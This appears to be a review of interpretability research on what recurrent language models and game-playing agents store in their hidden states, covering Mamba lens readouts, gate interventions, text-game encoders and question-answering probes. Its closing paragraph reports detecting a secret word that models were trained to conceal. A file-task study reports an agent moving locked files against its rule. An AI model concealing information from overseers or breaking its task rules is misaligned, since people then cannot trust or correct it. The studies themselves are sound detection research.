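A model can lose the wording of a passage but keep its content, or store an idea that the passage never mentions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a study of transformers, introduced the Jacobian lens, a method for finding such ideas. The lens estimates which words a vector inside the model would, on average, make the model more likely to say.

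Suppose a researcher slightly raises one entry of the residual-stream vector h in some layer. This changes the vectors in the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of all these rates of change, with a column for each entry of h and a row for each entry of the final vector. Gurnee and colleagues average it over many positions in 1,000 prompts, which removes effects that are peculiar to one context. The lens then uses the averaged table J in place of all the remaining layers:

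```
J = average of ∂(final-layer vectors) / ∂h
token scores = W_U · norm(J h)
```

W_U is the matrix the model uses to convert a final vector into a score for every token, and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The highest-scoring tokens describe the content of h. Unlike a probe, the lens needs no labelled examples, so it cannot itself learn the answers to a task. Its main limitation is that it finds only concepts named by a single token.

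In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) applied the same calculation to Mamba's recurrent state. They replaced h with a layer's state, so the derivative also includes effects that travel through the layer's later states. They tested the lens on six kinds of prompt with a known intermediate concept that is not the answer.

Their score depends on the concept's best rank in any layer. A concept whose best rank is r contributes about 1 − ½ log₁₀ r, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for tenth and 0 from the hundredth on. The table gives the results for a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters. The control in the last column applies the state lens after shuffling the state's entries.

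| Kind of prompt | Residual stream | State | Both combined | Shuffled state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with several steps | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 |
| Several languages | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 |
| Correcting typing errors | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 |

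The state scores higher than the residual stream in every row, and the low scores for the shuffled state show that its larger size is not the reason. However, the gap on order of operations, 0.795 for the state against 0.460 for the residual stream, exaggerates the difference in content. The logit lens, an older method that applies W_U to the residual stream without a Jacobian, scored 0.647 on the same prompts, so the residual stream contained information that its Jacobian lens missed. The state lens still beat the logit lens on all six kinds of prompt.

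Combining the state and the residual stream improved five of the six scores, so each holds information that the lens does not recover from the other. In Mamba-1 and two versions of Mamba-3, adding the state to the residual stream also improved scores for at least five kinds of prompt.

### A city that stays in the state

Wang and Reid also tracked single concepts from word to word. One prompt was "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with", which Mamba-2 correctly completed with "Canada". The prompt never mentions Seattle, but it appeared in the output of both lenses at the end of "Needle". In layer 28, the state lens then ranked "Seattle" first at every token through the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 in all layers during "its northern border", then reappeared, ranked first, at the last token.

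This resembles the way an LSTM's number units hold a value that stays hidden until an output gate opens. But it is one selected example, and another showed the opposite pattern. In a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" appeared in the residual stream near the end but never reached the state lens's top 100. Mamba-2 answered both questions correctly. The trace also does not show that the model used Seattle to find Canada. Washington State borders Canada, so a model could get from the Space Needle to the state and then to the answer without using the city.

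In a broader test, the researchers gave the models lists of 80 words and counted how many of the words a model had already read were among the state lens's five best predictions in at least one layer. Over the last quarter of the list, the average was 7.5 words for Mamba-1 and 6.7 for Mamba-2. These figures depend heavily on the method. When the researchers examined only some of Mamba-1's layers, the count was 0.3. When they instead split each of the same states into a small number of word directions, they found 18.7 words for Mamba-1 and 18.6 for Mamba-2.

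Some of the hits may also be guesses. The only list the paper prints consists of countries, first names, surnames and cities, including "Canada", "John" and "London". A state that kept only the fact that the list contained cities might well favour "London". Counting equally familiar names that were not on the list would show how often this happens.

Two transformers scored lower, with 2.1 and 0.7 words readable from the residual stream. A transformer keeps vectors for every earlier token in a separate cache, which the lens does not read, so it needs to carry fewer earlier words in the current token's vector. The lower scores therefore do not show that these two retain less.

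### Naming a concept without reasoning from it

To find out whether the readable content affects the output, Wang and Reid edited it. The lens gives each word a direction in the state. If a is the direction for the word the model was going to say and b is the direction for a target word, both of length 1, the edit is:

```
s_new = s + |s · a| (b − a)
```

The product s · a measures how strongly the state points towards the original word. The edit uses the absolute value of this product because a negative value would push the state away from the target. The researchers applied the edit at every prompt token in the middle half of the layers.

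In the simplest task, the model had to name a member of a category, such as a country. In one trial, Mamba-1 initially ranked "Canada" first and "Brazil" twentieth. Editing only the state moved "Brazil" up to second. The researchers counted an edit as successful if the target reached the top five.

A harder task required the model to use the edited concept. In one example, the researchers asked for Einstein's first name and changed Einstein to Newton, so the answer should have been "Isaac". When they edited both the state and the residual stream, all three Mamba models answered "Newton".

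| Model | Target in top five, state edited | Correct new answer, state edited | Correct new answer, both edited | Edited concept as answer, both edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 290 of 446 | 1 of 90 | 4 of 90 | 55 of 90 |
| Mamba-2 | 258 of 335 | 2 of 90 | 6 of 90 | 37 of 90 |
| Mamba-3 | 662 of 728 | 16 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 74 of 90 |

Random changes of the same size to the state never put the target in the top five in Mamba-1 or Mamba-2, and did so at most 10 times in Mamba-3, so the direction of the edit matters. But the lens finds directions by their average effect on the model's words, and an edit along such a direction should make the word more likely almost by design. The results in the first column therefore confirm that the state influences the output, but give little evidence about whether the model treats the edited content as a concept it can reason about.

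The harder task tests this better, although it is difficult for models of this size. Before any edit, they answered only 20 to 27 of the 90 original questions correctly, and they may not have known the answers to the altered ones. Mamba-3's 16 correct answers are still good evidence that its state can redirect its reasoning, because without an edit the model gave the new answer only once in 90 trials. Adding the residual edit eliminated all 16 successes, and in 11 of those cases the model named the edited concept instead. The added edit may have made the concept's name so likely that it displaced the answer, but the experiment does not identify the cause.

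An ablation casts more doubt on how much Mamba-2 relies on what the lens reads. Wang and Reid removed up to ten of the strongest word directions from the model's state at each token, in all 33 layers of the middle band. The model still answered all 37 questions that it had answered correctly before, so these answers did not depend on the readable part of the state. The information may also have been in the residual stream, or in parts of the state that the lens cannot read.

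### Looking up a number in a phone book

A model with a fixed-size state can keep only some of what it reads. In Mamba, the step size Δ_t controls the balance between the old state and the current token, and a larger step favours the current token. Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times*, found that in most layers of a small Mamba model, the step size tends to be larger at the start of a sentence and where a long phrase begins or ends. Many layers therefore replace more of their memory at these boundaries than between them. In the best layer of a larger model, the step size explained 22 per cent of the variation in how long people took to read each word, about as much as a standard measure of how unexpected the word is.

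Sentence boundaries are easy to recognise from nearby words. Yarden and colleagues tested a harder kind of selection, in which a token's importance depends on something much earlier in the text. They gave each model a name to look up, followed by a phone book, and then asked for that person's number. They tested two Mamba-2 models, the 8-billion-parameter one described earlier and Codestral Mamba, a 7.3-billion-parameter model for writing code.

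Because the name comes first, the model can ignore every other entry. The number has ten random digits, or about 33 bits, so the model should have room to store it. Yet accuracy fell steadily as the phone book grew. Earlier work had found that transformers do much better at this task.

The researchers then made a flagged version by adding only the word "target" before the right entry, as in "target Jane Doe". On long phone books, this more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy. Accuracy still declined as the phone books got longer, but less steeply.

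To test whether the model had failed to store the unflagged information in its state or had stored it but failed to retrieve it, they trained linear probes on the state. For this test they replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions, so each probe chose among 20 labels. They recorded the states after the target entry and after later entries, and trained a separate probe for each layer. With the flag, the probes identified the target's profession more accurately and in much earlier layers.

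Each probe had about 21 million weights and learned from 12,000 phone books, so it could have memorised a lot. The researchers tested it on other phone books and used the same kind of probe for both versions, so the difference between the versions is more trustworthy than either score alone. That difference suggests that much of the problem arises when the model writes to the state or maintains it, before it produces the answer.

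### Changing the gates on ten tokens

The probes could not establish what caused the difference, so Yarden and colleagues intervened on the gates. They recorded Δ_t in every layer at the ten digits of the target's number, with and without the flag. They then ran the model on the unflagged phone book, replacing Δ_t at these ten tokens with the values from the flagged one. Accuracy rose almost to the flagged level. Inserting the unflagged values into the run on the flagged phone book lowered accuracy to the unflagged level.

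They also multiplied the ten tokens' original gate values by a constant. A large enough constant made the model almost perfect on the unflagged phone book, while a small enough one brought its accuracy close to zero.

This is strong evidence because the intervention leaves the digits unchanged and alters only how strongly the model writes them into the state. The model's ordinary gates were then enough to preserve the number through the rest of the phone book, and its ordinary output was enough to read it. The intervention is no use as a remedy, because the researchers had to know where the answer was to apply it.

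The gates in a layer depend on the current token's vector, so that vector must already encode the entry's relevance for the gates to be set correctly. To investigate why the model does not set them correctly by itself, the researchers trained probes to distinguish the last digit of the target entry from the last digits of other entries. With the flag, relevance became decodable after one or two layers. Without it, the probes' accuracy kept improving for nearly ten layers, presumably because the model first has to match the name with one that appeared hundreds of tokens earlier and then pass the result on to the digits.

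With or without the flag, the gate values took about ten more layers to fully reflect relevance after a probe could read it from the token's vector. This delay probably comes from training. A layer computes its gates from the vector in essentially one linear step, so suitable gate weights could use any relevance information that a linear probe can read there.

To find out where the delay reduces accuracy, the researchers inserted the flagged gate values in the first layer, then in the first two, and so on through the network. Most of the accuracy gain came from inserting values in the early and middle layers, including layers where the vector already contains the relevance signal but the gates do not yet follow it. Inserting the whole flagged vector at the ten tokens, which also corrects the other coefficients of the update, gave a similar improvement, so the gates seem to be the main problem.

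### Limited capacity or late selection?

Researchers usually attribute Mamba's poor recall to the limited size of its state. Such a limit must exist, as Jelassi and colleagues proved for copying, but the calculations above suggest that these models fail long before they reach it. Even when the query comes after the phone book and the model has to remember everything, the numbers in 150 entries amount to only about 5,000 bits. In practice, recall depends on how much a trained model stores in a form it can retrieve.

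For the phone book with the name first, late selection is the better explanation, because changing ten gates would not have made the model almost perfect if the state had no room for the number. Other work supports this. *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba* gives exact constructions by which Mamba can solve a related recall task, although training may not find them. *Revealing and Mitigating the Local Pattern Shortcuts of Mamba* (2025) reports that Mamba relies on local patterns and has trouble retaining spread-out information. Adding a global-context gate with 4 million parameters raised a 130-million-parameter model's performance on such information from below 5 per cent to 80 per cent.

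However, late selection cannot explain everything. With the flag, information about which tokens are relevant is available almost immediately, yet accuracy still falls as the phone book grows. Retention may be the cause. An entry followed by 100 others must be retained over at least 1,200 more tokens, and a channel keeps half its value that long only if its average retention factor is about 0.9994. Late selection also does not explain the losses in rebuilt text, because the researchers gave no query in that test that would have made some tokens more relevant than others.

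The two explanations call for different remedies. A larger state would help a model that has run out of space, but not one that identifies the relevant entry too late. Yarden and colleagues suggest giving the gates other inputs. An LSTM's gates already read the layer's previous state, so they can compare a new word directly with what the layer has stored. But this makes each update depend nonlinearly on the one before, which Mamba avoids so that it can process a whole sequence in parallel during training. Better training might reduce the lag between vectors and gates in Mamba without changing the architecture.

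The evidence for late selection comes from two Mamba-2 models and one artificial task. Yarden and colleagues did not test Mamba-3, because the available models were too small to perform the task reliably. They expect it to behave similarly because its gates work on comparable principles.

### Hybrid models

Many newer models avoid the problem by combining Mamba layers with attention layers. One of them is NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token. Its attention layers keep a cache like a transformer's, so the model can store information in the recurrent states, the residual stream and the cache.

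Wang and Reid read Nemotron's recurrent states and residual stream, but not its cache. In the test with lists of 80 words, they could read an average of 3.1 words from Nemotron's states and 5.9 from Mamba-3's, although the lens covered 23 recurrent layers in each model. This difference would be expected if Nemotron's attention layers stored some of the exact words instead. But the two models also differ greatly in size and training, so the comparison cannot establish the reason.

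Nemotron's recurrent states still affect its output. Editing them alone put the target word in the top five in 489 of 621 trials. In another test, the researchers added a strong signal for a word to the states and asked the model which word they had injected. They also supplied the beginning of the answer, which stated that the model had detected something. Nemotron named the right word in 93 of 99 trials, compared with 49 of 101 for Mamba-3, 4 of 99 for Mamba-2 and none of 99 for Mamba-1. Because the researchers supplied that opening, the test shows that the injected word can reach the output, but not that the model would detect it unprompted.

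On questions that required reasoning from the edited concept, changing Nemotron's recurrent states alone produced the right new answer in 5 of 90 trials, while changing the residual stream alone did so in 16. Neither edit changed the cache, so the attention layers could still retrieve information about the original concept. In a pure Mamba model, later tokens cannot access anything missing from the recurrent states and the small buffers beside them. But a failed probe of the recurrent states in a hybrid like Nemotron does not show that the model has lost the information, because an attention layer may still be able to retrieve it.

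## Text-game agents and the meaning of what they read

In a text-based adventure game, the player reads a description of the surroundings, types a command such as "open window", and reads what happens next. Some agents play these games with a recurrent encoder that turns each description into a vector, which they use to choose a command. The encoder can learn from the game's rewards alone, without next-word prediction or labels for what the text means. Later experiments cast doubt on whether a high score shows that the encoder's vectors capture the meaning of the descriptions.

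### Choosing commands with an LSTM

Narasimhan, Kulkarni and Barzilay (2015), in *Language Understanding for Text-based Games using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an early agent of this kind, the LSTM-DQN. An LSTM reads the n words of a description and produces an output vector x_k after each one. The agent averages these outputs into a state vector v, and a second network uses v to compute a value Q for every verb and every object:

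```
v = (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n) / n
Q(command) = ½ [ Q(verb) + Q(object) ]
```

Q estimates the total reward that will follow, with later rewards counting for less. The agent usually gives the command with the highest value. Training then moves the estimate for that command towards a target:

```
target = r + γ × (highest Q for the next description)
```

r is the reward the agent has just received, and γ, set to 0.5, discounts later rewards. The error signal passes back through both networks, so the LSTM learns to produce whatever vectors help to predict reward. The LSTM starts afresh with each description, so the agent has no memory of earlier moves. Narasimhan and colleagues left out one quest because it required memory and planning.

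The agent played two games. Home World is set in a house with four rooms and has a vocabulary of 84 words. Fantasy World has a vocabulary of 1,340 words and up to 100 descriptions for a single room, and the task was to cross a broken bridge. Instead of the LSTM's vector, one baseline agent received an unordered list of the words in the description, and a second received an unordered list of its pairs of neighbouring words.

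| Agent | Home World quests completed (per cent) | Fantasy World quests completed (per cent) | Average reward in Fantasy World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random commands | about 10 | 5 | – |
| Words | 46 | 82 | −12.68 |
| Neighbouring pairs | 48 | 97 | −26.68 |
| LSTM-DQN | 100 | 96 | −11.33 |

The Home World quests are deliberately misleading. "Not you are sleepy now but you are hungry now" tells the player to eat, not sleep. Swapping "sleepy" and "hungry" reverses the instruction but keeps the same words and the same pairs of neighbouring words. Neither baseline can tell the two instructions apart, so a success rate of about half is to be expected if all the quests have this form.

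The LSTM clearly tells them apart. But Home World has only 12 quest descriptions and four rooms with at most three descriptions each, which makes at most 144 combinations, so an agent could succeed by recognising each text as a whole and remembering what to do. In Fantasy World, the agent given neighbouring word pairs completed as many quests as the LSTM-DQN but earned a lower average reward.

To see what the agent had learned, Narasimhan and colleagues used t-SNE to plot the LSTM's input word vectors. After training on Home World, these formed four groups, one for each room with its objects and quest words, so "hungry" was close to "kitchen" and "pizza". The vectors started at random, so the grouping must have come from the rewards. But it is also the grouping that the four quests reward, and the plot shows the LSTM's inputs rather than the state vector.

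The researchers listed two Fantasy World descriptions with their nearest neighbours by state vector. Each neighbour described the same place or one nearby, but it also shared words such as "bridge" or "gatehouse" with the original, so averaged word vectors might have found the same neighbours.

A transfer test gives better evidence. When the researchers moved the trained LSTM to a house with the same rooms but a different map, the agent found the best policy almost 20 training rounds sooner than an agent trained from scratch. The vectors therefore contained information the agent could reuse, at least for familiar rooms.

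### Replacing the text with hashes

Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021), in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, tested whether an agent needs the meaning of the text. Their agent, the DRRN, encodes the game's text with GRUs and each possible command with another GRU. A further network combines the vectors into a value for that command. The agent receives a description of its location, a list of what it is carrying and a list of commands the game will currently accept, and it chooses one of those commands.

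In one condition, the researchers reduced the text to the name of the location, such as "Living Room", and left the commands readable. In another, they replaced both texts and commands with hashes. A hash function always turns the same text into the same number. The researchers used this number to generate a random vector that stayed fixed throughout training. Changing a single word produces an unrelated vector, so the vectors identify texts but carry none of their meaning.

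They trained each version on 12 games written for people, with three runs per game. The table gives the average score at the end of training for seven of the games. The inverse-dynamics column shows the results of a remedy described below.

| Game | GRU | Location name only | Hashes | GRU with inverse dynamics | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deephome | 57 | 8.5 | 58 | 57.6 | 300 |
| Detective | 290 | 86.3 | 290 | 290 | 360 |
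| Library | 15.7 | 12.8 | 17 | 16.2 | 30 |
| Ludicorp | 12.7 | 11.6 | 14.8 | 13.5 | 150 |
| Pentari | 26.5 | 21.7 | 51.9 | 37.2 | 70 |
| Zork I | 39.4 | 29 | 35.5 | 43.1 | 350 |
| Zork III | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 7 |
| All 12 games (per cent of maximum) | 21 | 12 | 25 | 23 | 100 |

The hash agent did worse than the GRU agent only on Zork I. Its lead in average score comes mostly from Pentari, and without that game both agents would average about 20 per cent. So the hash agent matched the GRU agent rather than beating it, which is still surprising. Both also scored around 17 per cent when the researchers varied the games' random events between episodes.

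Memorisation explains how this is possible. The agents trained and scored on the same game, which usually responds the same way to the same commands. An agent that can recognise a text can learn which command led to points the last time that text appeared. The list of acceptable commands keeps the number of combinations manageable. The agent needs more than the location name, because the living room in Zork I has the same name before and after the player moves the rug that hides a trap door.

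A high game score is therefore poor evidence that the state holds meaning, just as a high probe score is poor evidence of learning if an untrained network matches it. The result shows only that an agent can reach these scores without meaning in its state, not that the GRU's state lacks meaning.

In another test, Yao and colleagues froze the encoders they had trained on Zork I and retrained only the rest of the agent on Zork III, the most similar game in the collection. The agent scored about 0.3 with hashes, which contain nothing learned, and even less with the GRU encoders. Yao and colleagues suspect that the GRU encoders had adapted too closely to the rewards of Zork I. A t-SNE plot of the GRU's encodings fits this explanation, because situations the agent had never reached appear in a separate region even when they resemble familiar ones.

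### Inferring the command from its effect

Yao and colleagues tried to make the encoder keep more of the text by giving it a second task, called inverse dynamics. From the vectors for the texts before and after a move, a decoder has to reconstruct the command that the agent gave. Another term requires the decoder to recover each command from its own vector:

```
loss = (error in Q)
       − log p(command | text before, text after)
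       − log p(command | its own vector)
```

In Zork I, the trap door may be closed in one description and open in the next. To infer the command "open trap", the encoder has to preserve this difference, even though opening the door earns no points by itself. The agent also received an extra reward wherever the command was hard to infer, which encouraged it to explore.

Average scores rose only slightly, from 21 to 23 per cent of the maximum. The effect on exploration in Zork I was larger. The three runs reached highest scores of 54, 94 and 113, while no run of any other version got above 55. This larger effect may come as much from the extra reward as from better vectors, because the study did not test the two separately.

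The transfer to Zork III is stronger evidence that the vectors improved. With the frozen encoders from this version, the agent scored about 1 out of 7 after 10,000 steps, while agents trained on Zork III from scratch scored about 0.4 after 100,000. The score is still low, and the encoders may have benefited from the wider range of Zork I text encountered through exploration.

### When removing the encoder hurts

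A year later, Gu, Yao and colleagues (2022) reported an apparently opposite result in *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games*. They started from a different weakness of the DRRN, that it sees only the current text. For example, a player about to enter a dark cellar needs a lantern, but the current description may not include its location.

Their agent keeps the GRUs and adds two hashes that together approximate the full state of the game. One identifies the current room by its name and the names of the rooms next to it. The other covers the latest description of every room the agent has visited. For comparison, the researchers also used a hash of the true state, taken from the game's software. They then removed all the GRUs from both versions.

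The table shows averages over six games, chosen because agents with more elaborate memory had done well on them. The first two rows are Yao and colleagues' results for the same games.

| What the agent receives | Average (per cent of maximum) | Zork I |
|---|---|---|
| GRU vectors of the current text | 28 | 39.4 |
| Separate hashes of the current text | 34 | 35.5 |
| GRU vectors and approximate state hashes | 36 | 51.2 |
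| GRU vectors and true state hash | 37 | 53.6 |
| Approximate state hashes only | 21 | 4.1 |
| True state hash only | 22 | 6.3 |

The approximation worked almost as well as the true state, so a simple record of rooms made up for most of what the current text leaves out. But without the GRUs, even the true state gave much worse results than the hashes of Yao and colleagues, which contain no information about the past.

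The reason, according to Gu and colleagues, is that the earlier agent had separate hashes for the latest message, the items carried and the location. If two situations differ only in what the player is carrying, most of the agent's input is the same, so much of what it learned in one applies to the other. A single hash of the true state changes completely whenever anything in the game changes. If ten doors and windows elsewhere can each be open or closed, one room has 2^10 = 1,024 true states with unrelated vectors, and what the agent learns in one doesn't help in the others. Separate hashes of the room's description and the player's possessions would be the same in all of them.

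Even when the agent knows the true state, it therefore has to apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones, not just tell situations apart. Separate hashes allow this when a whole part of the text is identical, while a GRU can also do it when two texts are only similar. This can also do harm, because adding "lantern" to a long list of possessions may barely change the GRU's vector, even though the lantern decides whether the player survives in the dark. These differences may be why GRUs and hashes work best together.

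Gu and colleagues conclude that the drop confirms the importance of semantic representations. Their experiment does not quite establish this, because removing the GRUs removes the division of the text into parts as well as its meaning. An agent using separate hashes, which also carry no meaning, averaged 34 per cent on these games. The paper lacks a comparison with an agent that uses both separate hashes and the state hash. If that agent matched the full one, the GRUs would have contributed little beyond the division into parts. The full agent also used attention and inverse dynamics to improve its text vectors, and removing either lowered its score on Zork I.

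### Games the agent has not seen

Memorised texts are of little use in a new game, so Yao and colleagues and later researchers recommend testing agents on unseen games. In *An Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents for Text-based Games*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2022) trained agents with several kinds of encoder on sets of 100 generated games and tested them on 20 others. The GRU and LSTM agents fully learned only the easiest type of training game, in which the player looks for a coin. On unseen games, agents of all kinds generally scored below 40 per cent of the maximum, and no encoder was consistently best.

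Success on unseen games can be misleading too. In *Counting to Explore and Generalize in Text-based Games*, Yuan, Côté and colleagues (2018) tested agents in mazes with many dead ends. They expected agents to need to remember which exits they had tried, and gave some of them an LSTM that carried a state from move to move. An agent without this memory received only the current text and its previous command, yet it was nearly perfect on new mazes. It had learned to try the exits in anticlockwise order, which always works in a maze without loops.

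### Memory as text

In *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs to Generalize on Text-Based Games*, Adhikari, Yuan and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that updates a recurrent hidden state after every move and decodes it into a table of relations between objects, such as what is in the kitchen. On unseen cooking games, the best version scored 24.2 per cent higher on average than an agent without memory. They also report that the table contains information that helps a probe predict relations.

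Most text-game agents of 2025 and 2026 are language models that keep their memory as text or records outside the network. In *Playing With AI* (2026), chatbots play Zork I with the whole conversation so far in the prompt. The agent in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) receives a summary of the game, retrieved memories and its most recent steps, while *Actions Should EARN Their Credit* (2026) stores routes and a record of which actions worked. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) keeps an explicit list of where each object might be, with probabilities.

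Anyone can read such a memory without a probe, but the model still has to interpret it. Researchers have done little to test what the model's internal state then contains about the game. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on a Llama-2 agent in two text environments to predict whether the agent was on course to succeed, rather than where things were. In the household game ALFWorld, accuracy ranged from 60 to 95 per cent. Every figure is a multiple of 5, which suggests only about 20 test examples per step.

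In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) probed transformers trained on game transcripts for facts about the game. The probes got every fact about an object or pair of objects right in 95 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 82 per cent for a baseline without a language model. However, these transformers were predicting text rather than playing for points.

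Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested whether an agent uses its written notes, in a file-moving task rather than a game. The agent must not move locked files, and its prompt contains the full history of events. The researchers chose moments when the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then announced an event that locked it. When the language model Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning first, it moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases with its notes in the prompt and in 10 without them. The notes influenced its actions even after they had become wrong. When it reasoned first, with the notes still in the prompt, it moved the file in 21 cases.

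## Asking questions of an exploring agent's memory

The hidden state of an agent that sees only images contains no words, so researchers train probes to read facts from it, usually a separate probe for each fact, such as the agent's position. In *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) trained one probe that also takes an English question as input, so it could answer questions about colour, shape, number and location.

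### A room of coloured objects

The agent explores an L-shaped 3D room containing a random selection of objects, drawn from 50 kinds, such as chairs, teddies and boats, in ten colours. At every step it receives a small first-person image, and a two-layer LSTM with 256 units per layer serves as its memory. It earns one point each time it reaches an object it has not yet visited. Once it has visited them all, every object is worth a point again. An episode lasts 900 steps. All objects are worth the same, whatever their kind or colour, so the agent can score well without recording what it has found.

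The probe, or decoder, is a second LSTM that starts from the agent's hidden state instead of zeros. A small network turns the question into a vector, and the decoder receives this vector at each of 12 steps before choosing a one-word answer. The decoder's errors train only the decoder, because the researchers stop the error signal at the hidden state. They score the answer at the end of the episode, when the object in question may have been out of view for a long time.

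Two controls help interpret the scores. A question-only agent receives blank images, so its decoder can use only regularities in the questions and answers. Another agent receives the decoder's error signal, which trains it to store the answers.

Das and colleagues also trained two agents to predict future images while exploring. One, SimCore, predicts the image itself. The other uses contrastive predictive coding and only has to distinguish the true future image from images from other episodes. The table gives each agent's decoder accuracy in per cent. The row on comparisons has two figures because the researchers asked about both shapes and colours.

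| Example question | Question-only | Plain LSTM | Contrastive | SimCore | Trained on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What shape is the green object? | 4 | 4 | 6 | 72 | 96 |
| What is the color of the chair? | 10 | 10 | 8 | 81 | 81 |
| Is there a cushion? | 63 | 54 | 64 | 72 | 60 |
| How many chairs are there? | 24 | 34 | 39 | 39 | 45 |
| How many blue objects are there? | 24 | 38 | 39 | 57 | 57 |
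| Are there the same number of tables as chairs? | 49, 70 | 53, 70 | 50, 70 | 56, 73 | 51, 76 |
| What is the red object near the table? | 4 | 4 | 6 | 30 | 41 |
| What is the color of the chair near the table? | 9 | 9 | 10 | 59 | 72 |
| All questions | 29 | 31 | 32 | 60 | 63 |

The overall scores understate the differences between the agents, because a decoder can do fairly well on yes-or-no questions by guessing. On the six other types, the average score is 12.5 per cent for the question-only agent, 16.5 for the plain LSTM, 56 for SimCore and 65 for the agent trained on the answers. That last score is not a strict upper limit, since SimCore did better than the agent trained on the answers on "Is there a cushion?". Training on many kinds of question at once perhaps involves trade-offs.

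All the agents explored well and visited every object more than once per episode, except the question-only agent, which could not see. The two predictive agents earned the most reward, but the state of one of them, the contrastive agent, was almost useless for naming a shape or colour. An agent's success at exploring therefore did not show what it had stored, just as a high score in a text game did not show whether an agent's state held the meaning of the text.

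The plain LSTM clearly beat the question-only agent on counting. It may have stored something about quantity without identifying the objects. The agents receive their previous reward as an input, and rewards can come faster in a fuller room, so the rate of reward could roughly indicate the number of objects.

The plain LSTM kept very little, while text encoders retained tense and number even when their tasks did not require them. But the text encoders started from word vectors that often carried these properties already. An agent that sees pixels must first learn to recognise a chair, and the exploration reward does little to train it to distinguish one from a car.

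### Why predicting images changes the memory

SimCore comes from Gregor, Jimenez Rezende and colleagues (2019), in *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL*. It adds a simulation network that starts from the agent's state at a random moment and runs forward without seeing any new images:

```
s_0     = h_t
s_{k+1} = LSTM(s_k, a_{t+k})
loss    = −log p(image at step t+k | s_k)
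```

Here a_{t+k} is the action the agent took k steps later. In the room experiment, the simulation ran for up to 16 steps. When the agent turns around during those steps, the network can predict the new view only if h_t encodes what was behind the agent. The loss therefore trains the agent's LSTM to retain information about objects that are no longer in view.

Training a model to predict only the next image does little to preserve its older memories. As Gregor and colleagues argue, the last few images almost determine the next one in practice, so the loss hardly depends on those memories. Next-image prediction would be enough in theory, because a model that always gets the next image right can predict any future one step at a time.

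Gregor and colleagues tested this in a simulated city by decoding a top-down map from the states of models trained only on first-person views. When a new building came into view, it appeared on the decoded map and stayed there after it left the view. The maps improved as the models predicted further ahead, up to a point, and models that predicted images benefited most from doing so. The contrastive method gave the best estimates of the agent's position but poor maps. They suggest that a network can tell the true image from the alternatives by tracking the agent's position, and that it can rule out images from other episodes without a map because those images look so different.

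This probably explains much of the contrastive agent's failure in the room of objects. Its state still held some information about the room, since Das and colleagues could reconstruct a top-down view better from it than from the plain LSTM's state. However, the decoder could not use that information to answer questions.

A later experiment also found that an extra prediction task can determine what a probe finds. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained GRU agents to find food and water and avoid predators in a large world of which they saw only a small part. Some agents also had to predict their own position relative to where they started. In agents trained without this task, a linear probe could not recover the position from the state better than chance. These agents did worse in large arenas but not in small ones, so whether an agent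 needs a piece of information can depend on the setting. The result is less surprising than SimCore's, because the extra task trained the network on the property that the probe later looked for, whereas SimCore never received the words "red" or "chair".

### Deeper decoders and unseen pairs

The plain LSTM's state might have contained the answers in a form the decoder could not read. To test this, Das and colleagues varied how many steps the decoder ran before answering. With SimCore, accuracy rose as the number of steps increased from one to 12, then fell. Accuracy with the plain LSTM stayed at chance regardless of the number of steps.

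With more steps, the decoder can compute more of the answer itself, so SimCore's 72 per cent on shape does not mean that its state contains an explicit label for each object. But the researchers used the same decoder for both agents, so the difference in scores must come from the agents' states. The agent trained on the answers also shows that an LSTM of this size can hold the information. However, all the decoders shared one basic design, so their failure does not prove that the plain LSTM's state contained no information about the shapes.

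The researchers next tested whether the decoder had merely memorised which states go with which answers. They removed certain combinations of colour and shape from its training questions. For example, the decoder never had to answer "table" when asked for the shape of the blue object, although it learned about blue cars and green tables. With SimCore's states, the decoder was well above chance on the missing combinations, though less accurate than on familiar ones.

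If the state had an unrelated code for every combination, a decoder trained on blue cars and green tables could not recognise a blue table, so the codes must have something in common. But the state may not represent colour and shape separately. It could contain a rough picture of the table, from which the decoder had learned to recognise the shape in any colour. The restriction also applied only to the decoder's questions, so the agent may have seen many blue tables. Das and colleagues therefore call their evidence for composition in the state circumstantial. A more direct test would be to swap the part of the state that encodes "blue" for one that encodes "green", as researchers did with words in movement commands.

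The researchers repeated the main comparison in DeepMind Lab, another 3D environment, without adjusting any training settings. Each room held six objects, and the questions were only about colour. SimCore again did best, and the other two agents did about equally well. None of these experiments changed the agent's state to see whether the agent would act differently, so they do not show whether SimCore uses the information its decoder can read.

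### Question-answering probes for language models

Researchers now use a similar method on large language models. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of language models to answer free-form questions about activations inserted into their prompts. In one test, the activations came from models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21 per cent of cases, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method that examines a model's internals. The best oracles equalled or beat every other method on three of four such tests.

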